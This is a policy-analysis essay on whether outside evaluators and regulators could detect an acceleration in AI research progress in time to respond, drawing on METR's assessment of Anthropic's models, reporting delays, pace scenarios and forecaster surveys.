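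Companies would have an incentive to relabel work, more so under a cap than under a disclosure requirement alone. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, therefore prefer a definition that wrongly counts some harmless work over one that misses work that speeds up progress. They reject the simplest definition, which would count everything an AI company does, because companies could then no longer use their remaining compute for safety research. Dean and Larsen think that a basic audit would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company reporting 15% could be using 21%. An error of that size would be serious for a cap but less serious for detecting a trend, as long as it stayed roughly constant.

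Security is a harder objection to answer than commercial secrecy. A database listing every experiment, user and dataset would be very valuable to a spy, and copies at a regulator would give attackers another target. The auditor could instead inspect the records on the company's premises and take away only the totals. This would also protect research methods, which Anthropic said it wanted to keep from competitors when it redacted METR's assessment.

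METR's assessment also suggests the cost would be small. It took roughly 28 person-weeks, so repeating it four times a year at five companies would take about 12 full-time evaluators. Even at $500,000 each, they would cost $6 million a year. Anthropic's compute spending alone is running at close to $40 billion a year. Company staff would have to spend time on interviews and data, but people who understand frontier training and don't work for a company that does it are probably scarcer. News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, so demand for such people will grow.

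Evaluators with public funding and a legal right of access would not need a company's invitation. The evaluators that Anthropic plans to embed could show what a legal duty should contain. But Anthropic could still change the terms, and competitors that published nothing would not face the same scrutiny.

Compute records would show very little of the evaluation done by models, because grading uses little chip time relative to its influence on training. Companies could include in the same report the share of training scores that came from models, weighted by their effect on training, and the share that people checked at random. Neither figure would reveal a rubric or a training method.

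## Whether detection would leave time to act

Detecting an acceleration is useful only if someone can still respond to it. Five delays separate the first detectable sign from a working response. Evaluators have to gather enough data to tell a new trend from noise, the company has to report it, outsiders have to check the report, someone with authority has to decide what to do, and the response has to take effect. Detection comes in time if

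*d*<sub>data</sub> + *d*<sub>report</sub> + *d*<sub>check</sub> + *d*<sub>decision</sub> + *d*<sub>effect</sub> < *T*,

where *T* is the time from the first detectable sign to the last moment at which the response would still help.

*T* depends on the response. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if a company soon trained an AI system able to replace its researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe. Better security would have to be in place before the theft, while a duty to publish figures could still help afterwards. *T* also shrinks as progress speeds up, but most of the delays don't. If the pace doubles, an ability that was three years away is 18 months away, but a legislature still needs just as long to pass a law.

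### The one case with known dates

Anthropic's August risk report described the models it had on 15 July 2026. The company published it 30 days later, on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. On 5 November, 113 days after 15 July, METR, an outside evaluator, published its view that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR waited 28 days for access to begin, had access for 78 days and published a week after that access ended.

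If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the earlier pace, it made as much progress in the 113 days as it would previously have made in about 226. At 1.3 or 3 times the old pace, neither of which would have surprised METR, the equivalent would be 147 or 339 days. On an index that used to rise by 14 points a year, 226 days of progress is almost 9 points. Anthropic's loss chart also shows unreleased models from August and September, so by November the company already had newer models than the ones the verdict covered.

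The 113 days cover only the reporting and the checking. METR dates the start of the faster trend to October 2025, about nine months before 15 July, and some of that time was spent gathering enough scores to detect it. Anthropic decided quickly, declaring the threshold met on 10 November. The response may take much longer. Clymer and colleagues warned in 2025 that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation.

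An evaluator already working inside the company would have saved the 28 days and probably much of the 78, because METR's team had to familiarize itself with the data. METR's review of the February risk report was also slow, coming out on 8 May, at least about ten weeks after the report.

If a new law took two years, AI progressing at the doubled pace would advance as much in that time as it previously did in four years. If lawmakers started only after an outside check like METR's, the whole process would take 843 days, equivalent to about 4.6 years at the former pace. Two years isn't an especially pessimistic assumption, since California's register of AI auditors, which a law already requires, need not be fully running until 26 months after METR's report.

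### Three paths from a doubled pace

How much a delay matters depends on how the pace of progress changes next. Suppose progress today is running at twice the historical rate. The pace could stay there, compound by doubling each year, or fade, with the extra speed halving every six months as bottlenecks take effect. Lifland and colleagues assume roughly the compounding path in one run of their model, where AI's help raises the pace from 1.2 times the historical rate in May 2026 to 1.7 times in November.

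| | Steady doubling | Compounding | Fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace after a year, relative to the old rate | 2 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Former progress in 113 days | 226 days | 252 days | 205 days |
| Former progress in one year | 2 years | 2.9 years | 1.5 years |
| Former progress in two years | 4 years | 8.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Time to reach an ability once three years away | 18 months | 12 months | 28 months |

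Test scores can't distinguish these paths early on. After 113 days, the paths differ by less than 2 index points, and a single model's score is uncertain by about 3. A law that takes two years to pass arrives in time only if the pace slows, and even then it leaves less than four months to notice the problem, check it and put the law into effect.

On the steady path, the uplift AI gives to researchers' labour has to keep growing, because ideas get harder to find. AI's share of research and the compute a company gives its own agents should therefore rise first, while scores still climb in a straight line. If the line then steepens, quarterly reports on internal models would probably show it after two to four issues, because it takes six to 12 months to tell two slopes apart. A yearly report could also show it if it gave a dated score for every internal model, but by then the change might be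 more than a year old.

If the pace compounds, the earliest sign may be that each index point raises researchers' output by more than the last. Lifland and colleagues think this has already begun at Anthropic. AI should also start to take the lead in choosing research directions, and companies should take less and less time to make the same gain from one internal model to the next. After nine months the index would be about 6 points above the steady path, which a quarterly report could show. A yearly report would arrive just as the company reached the ability that had once been three years away.

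A fading speed-up would show first in queues for chips and in the number of experiments per researcher. That number had nearly levelled off at OpenAI by November, as one would expect early in such a fade. Staff might still report high productivity for months. A yearly total would mislead, because a gain of about 22 points could come from a pace that began at double the old rate and then fell, or from one that held steady at 1.5 times the old rate. These two cases call for different responses, and telling them apart requires figures from within the year.

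### What forecasters expect

In an August 2025 pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, how likely a threefold acceleration was. The survey defined this as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. A hypothetical panel of experts would compare models built with different methods by judging their economic value.

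The median expert gave a probability of 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought post-training was the part most likely to speed up and doubted that the growth of physical compute would. A steady doubling would not meet the survey's definition, because two years would hold only four years of former progress. The compounding path would meet it easily. (The comparison is rough, since the survey's baseline period is older than the one METR used for Anthropic.)

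The survey also asked what evidence would change people's minds. If AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, which closed most of the gap. The experts' median moved by only half a percentage point, which is odd for evidence that ought to matter so much to them, but with eight people I would not read much into that. Scores above the human level on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would have been weak evidence to respondents, because many already expected such scores by 2027. METR itself calls the results only suggestive.

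Experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about the consequences. The survey covered four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID or world energy use doubling or halving in a year. Experts' median probability estimates were above 18% for every event, and superforecasters' were below 0.5%. The gap remained even under the assumption of a tenfold acceleration. Two people could therefore agree that progress had sped up threefold and still disagree about whether anyone needed to act.

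Forecasts made since METR's November report put *T* much lower. If AI's help keeps compounding as it does in Cotra's simplest extrapolation, a law that takes two years to put in place would come at least a year after superintelligence.

Lifland and colleagues, from the group behind *AI 2027*, forecast when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. Extrapolating simple trends gives dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate of the current pace, gives a median of February 2027. If METR took another 113 days to assess the models Anthropic had on 5 November 2026, it would publish on 26 February 2027.

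These dates warrant caution because less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the same model had assigned a probability under 4% to the speed-up that METR then reported. The METR report was also the biggest influence on the forecasts, so an error in its estimate would shift most of them together.

### The argument that institutions would fail to notice

The pessimistic argument has four premises: the best evidence is private, the measures lag, people dispute the thresholds, and decisions are slow. Together they imply that a dangerous acceleration could be over before any institution reacted.

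When Anthropic published its measurements of AI development, it acknowledged that "today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs." Only the scores of unreleased models made the claim of a single jump hard to defend. The Next Web gives an example of how long private facts can stay private. Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons were off for contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026, and the risk report that disclosed this came out in August.

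Outsiders detected the 2026 acceleration, some of them early. *METR Time Horizons* used public figures to argue that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Anthropic said in mid-2026 that models were improving at an accelerating rate. According to Mowshowitz, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Private evidence later settled how large the change was and whether it had lasted. The public already had several reasons to suspect it by then, though a less open company could have left far fewer clues.

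Kinniment and colleagues report difficulty in testing research skills, which suggests that the lag in measurement may be getting worse. Toner and colleagues rank these skills from engineering, through experiments and ideas, up to strategy. They warn that tests of strategy might show little progress until shortly before full automation.

Their partial answer is to measure how quickly AI moves from one rung to the next, which gives some warning about the last. Other measures can be taken before a model is finished. For example, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude led had risen steeply by August, months before METR's verdict. But that rise came after the faster trend had begun in October 2025, so it was a leading indicator of the public finding, not of the acceleration itself.

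A dispute over a threshold can delay a response that depends on the exact number, but everyone can still see that progress has sped up. Anthropic and METR could disagree about a borderline figure without either doubting that progress was much faster than before.

The premise that decisions are slow holds up best. Companies and individuals can move fast. Anthropic made its declaration five days after METR's report, and Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts on the same day. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that within two weeks Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had called for a pause. But statements are much easier to produce than new security measures, tested safeguards or laws. The evidence from 2026 therefore counts against the claim that institutions would fail to notice acceleration, but it doesn't show whether they would do enough afterwards.

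### Noticing, agreeing on the cause and acting

People can notice an acceleration and still disagree about its cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's finding about pace but doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. He attributes about as much of it to extra compute for experiments as to AI. He calculates that if that compute had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would have been 1.24 times as fast with no additional help from AI. A company whose researchers became more productive would have good reason to give them more chips.

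He also finds the staff's reported uplift implausible. Under his assumptions, a company whose researchers worked seven times as fast would rather dismiss 98% of them than give up its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the current models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's compute, from which he derives an uplift of about 1.3. This is a useful check on the polls at Anthropic, though it comes from a different company and leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed.

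More data might not end such disputes. Toner and colleagues found that participants in the Georgetown workshop kept talking past one another because they pictured research differently. Besides an explosion, a fizzle and the limit set by Amdahl's law, Toner and colleagues describe an expanding pie, in which people keep finding new kinds of necessary work that AI can't yet do.

People who expect fast AI progress and people who expect slow progress can each explain evidence that seems to contradict their view. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, someone expecting slow progress could see a basic limit, while someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools. When AI automates more tasks, those expecting fast progress take it as a sign that rapid progress will continue. Those expecting slow progress reply that these tasks were the easy ones to specify and check,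 so the next obstacle is closer. If both views predict the same observation, it should not change anyone's mind.

Researchers can test competing accounts of AI progress by looking for observations on which their predictions differ and recording those predictions beforehand. METR's pilot found one such observation, AI outperforming people on month-long research projects, which brought the two groups' median forecasts within 2.5 points of each other. This is encouraging, but by the time AI does so, a company may already be close to automating its research. If the range of research tasks were expanding, researchers' time would instead shift towards tasks that had not existed a year earlier.

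Some responses to faster AI progress don't require agreement on its cause. If models improve faster than evaluators can test them, slower releases or more evaluators would help whether AI, chips or new staff are responsible. The cause matters more for forecasts, because the supply of extra chips runs out, while AI's help may compound. Tadepalli adds that the automation of AI research is not in itself evidence that superintelligence is near, since progress in other fields may need data that AI companies lack. Toner and colleagues think a lag in those fields could give governments time to respond.

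People can also agree to act while their forecasts differ. Three weeks after METR's report, Patel (2026) hosted Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Both thought either figure was high enough that society needed a serious plan.

### False alarms and missed alarms

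Some apparent accelerations occur because the faster-growing part of a total becomes a larger share of it. Todd reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this increase in the growth rate could come from the rising share of Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year. Suppose one company grows tenfold every year, another grows 3.5-fold, and the faster one starts with a tenth of their combined revenue. The total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company has accelerated.

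How much harm a false alarm does depends on what it triggers. Ho and colleagues' fast method detects a doubling in the pace of progress within about three months, but gives a false alarm 38% of the time when nothing has changed. If a regulator ran a test with that error rate every quarter for ten quarters and sent in a team like METR's after each alarm, it would carry out about four unnecessary investigations. At 28 person-weeks each, they would take a little over two years of one person's work. The fast test is clearly the better choice for triggering an investigation, because waiting for a stricter one could take a year, and at the doubled pace the extra nine months would bring as much progress as 18 months did before.

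A company that mistakenly halts training for six months loses that development time and may let a less careful competitor take the lead. The mistake could also make people less willing to respond to the next warning. Tadepalli thinks forecasters have revised their forecasts too quickly in response to METR's report, and suspects that they respond more readily to evidence of fast progress than to evidence against it. He thinks they should weigh findings such as Google's rapid return to the front despite research automation that looks closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's.

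Missing a speed-up does more harm if progress compounds than if the speed-up fades. In the first year, it puts governance almost two years of progress behind, measured at the former pace, compared with about half a year if the speed-up fades. The loss is far larger in the second year if progress keeps compounding. Early scores can't be used to tell which path a company is on, so the case for a low-burden early response rests mainly on the possibility of compounding, even for someone who thinks that unlikely.

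### Responses agreed in advance

Governments and companies could make some decisions before an alarm, so that the slowest step is finished while there is still time. Toner and colleagues recommend "break-glass plans" for a rapid rise in capabilities. Suppose a law already required companies to report quarterly figures within 30 days of each quarter's end and gave evaluators another 30 days to check any alarming figure, after which a set response began automatically. The response would start within about five months of the change first affecting the figures. On the compounding path, that would leave roughly seven months before the company reaches the ability that was once three years away.

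An automatic response needs rules for when it ends as well as when it starts. Extra logging and evaluator access could begin at the first alarm and lapse after 90 days unless the evaluators confirmed it. A limit on training would begin only after they confirmed the alarm. False alarms from a noisy test would then do little harm, and a company would have a reason to give the evaluators what they needed to show that an alarm was false.

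Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed common limits on AI development. Kaplan explains that each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Faster progress would bring a company to the limit sooner, but would not reduce the time it had to meet the milestone. The plan therefore would not require anyone to determine whether the pace of progress had doubled, or why.

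A company could use reinforcement learning to make its models much better at research without moving closer to the proposed limit, which is based on pretraining loss. Kaplan thinks a complete scheme would have to make up for this and other drawbacks. Each company would also rely on its competitors to stop at the same point.

Fixing a response in law carries two further risks. Some workshop participants with government experience told Toner and colleagues that AI companies were willing to share information informally. Strict duties could give their lawyers more control over what the companies share, and could lock in measurements that soon go out of date. A law could reduce the second risk by setting the deadlines, the evaluators' right of access and the consequences, while letting a regulator revise the list of measurements each year.
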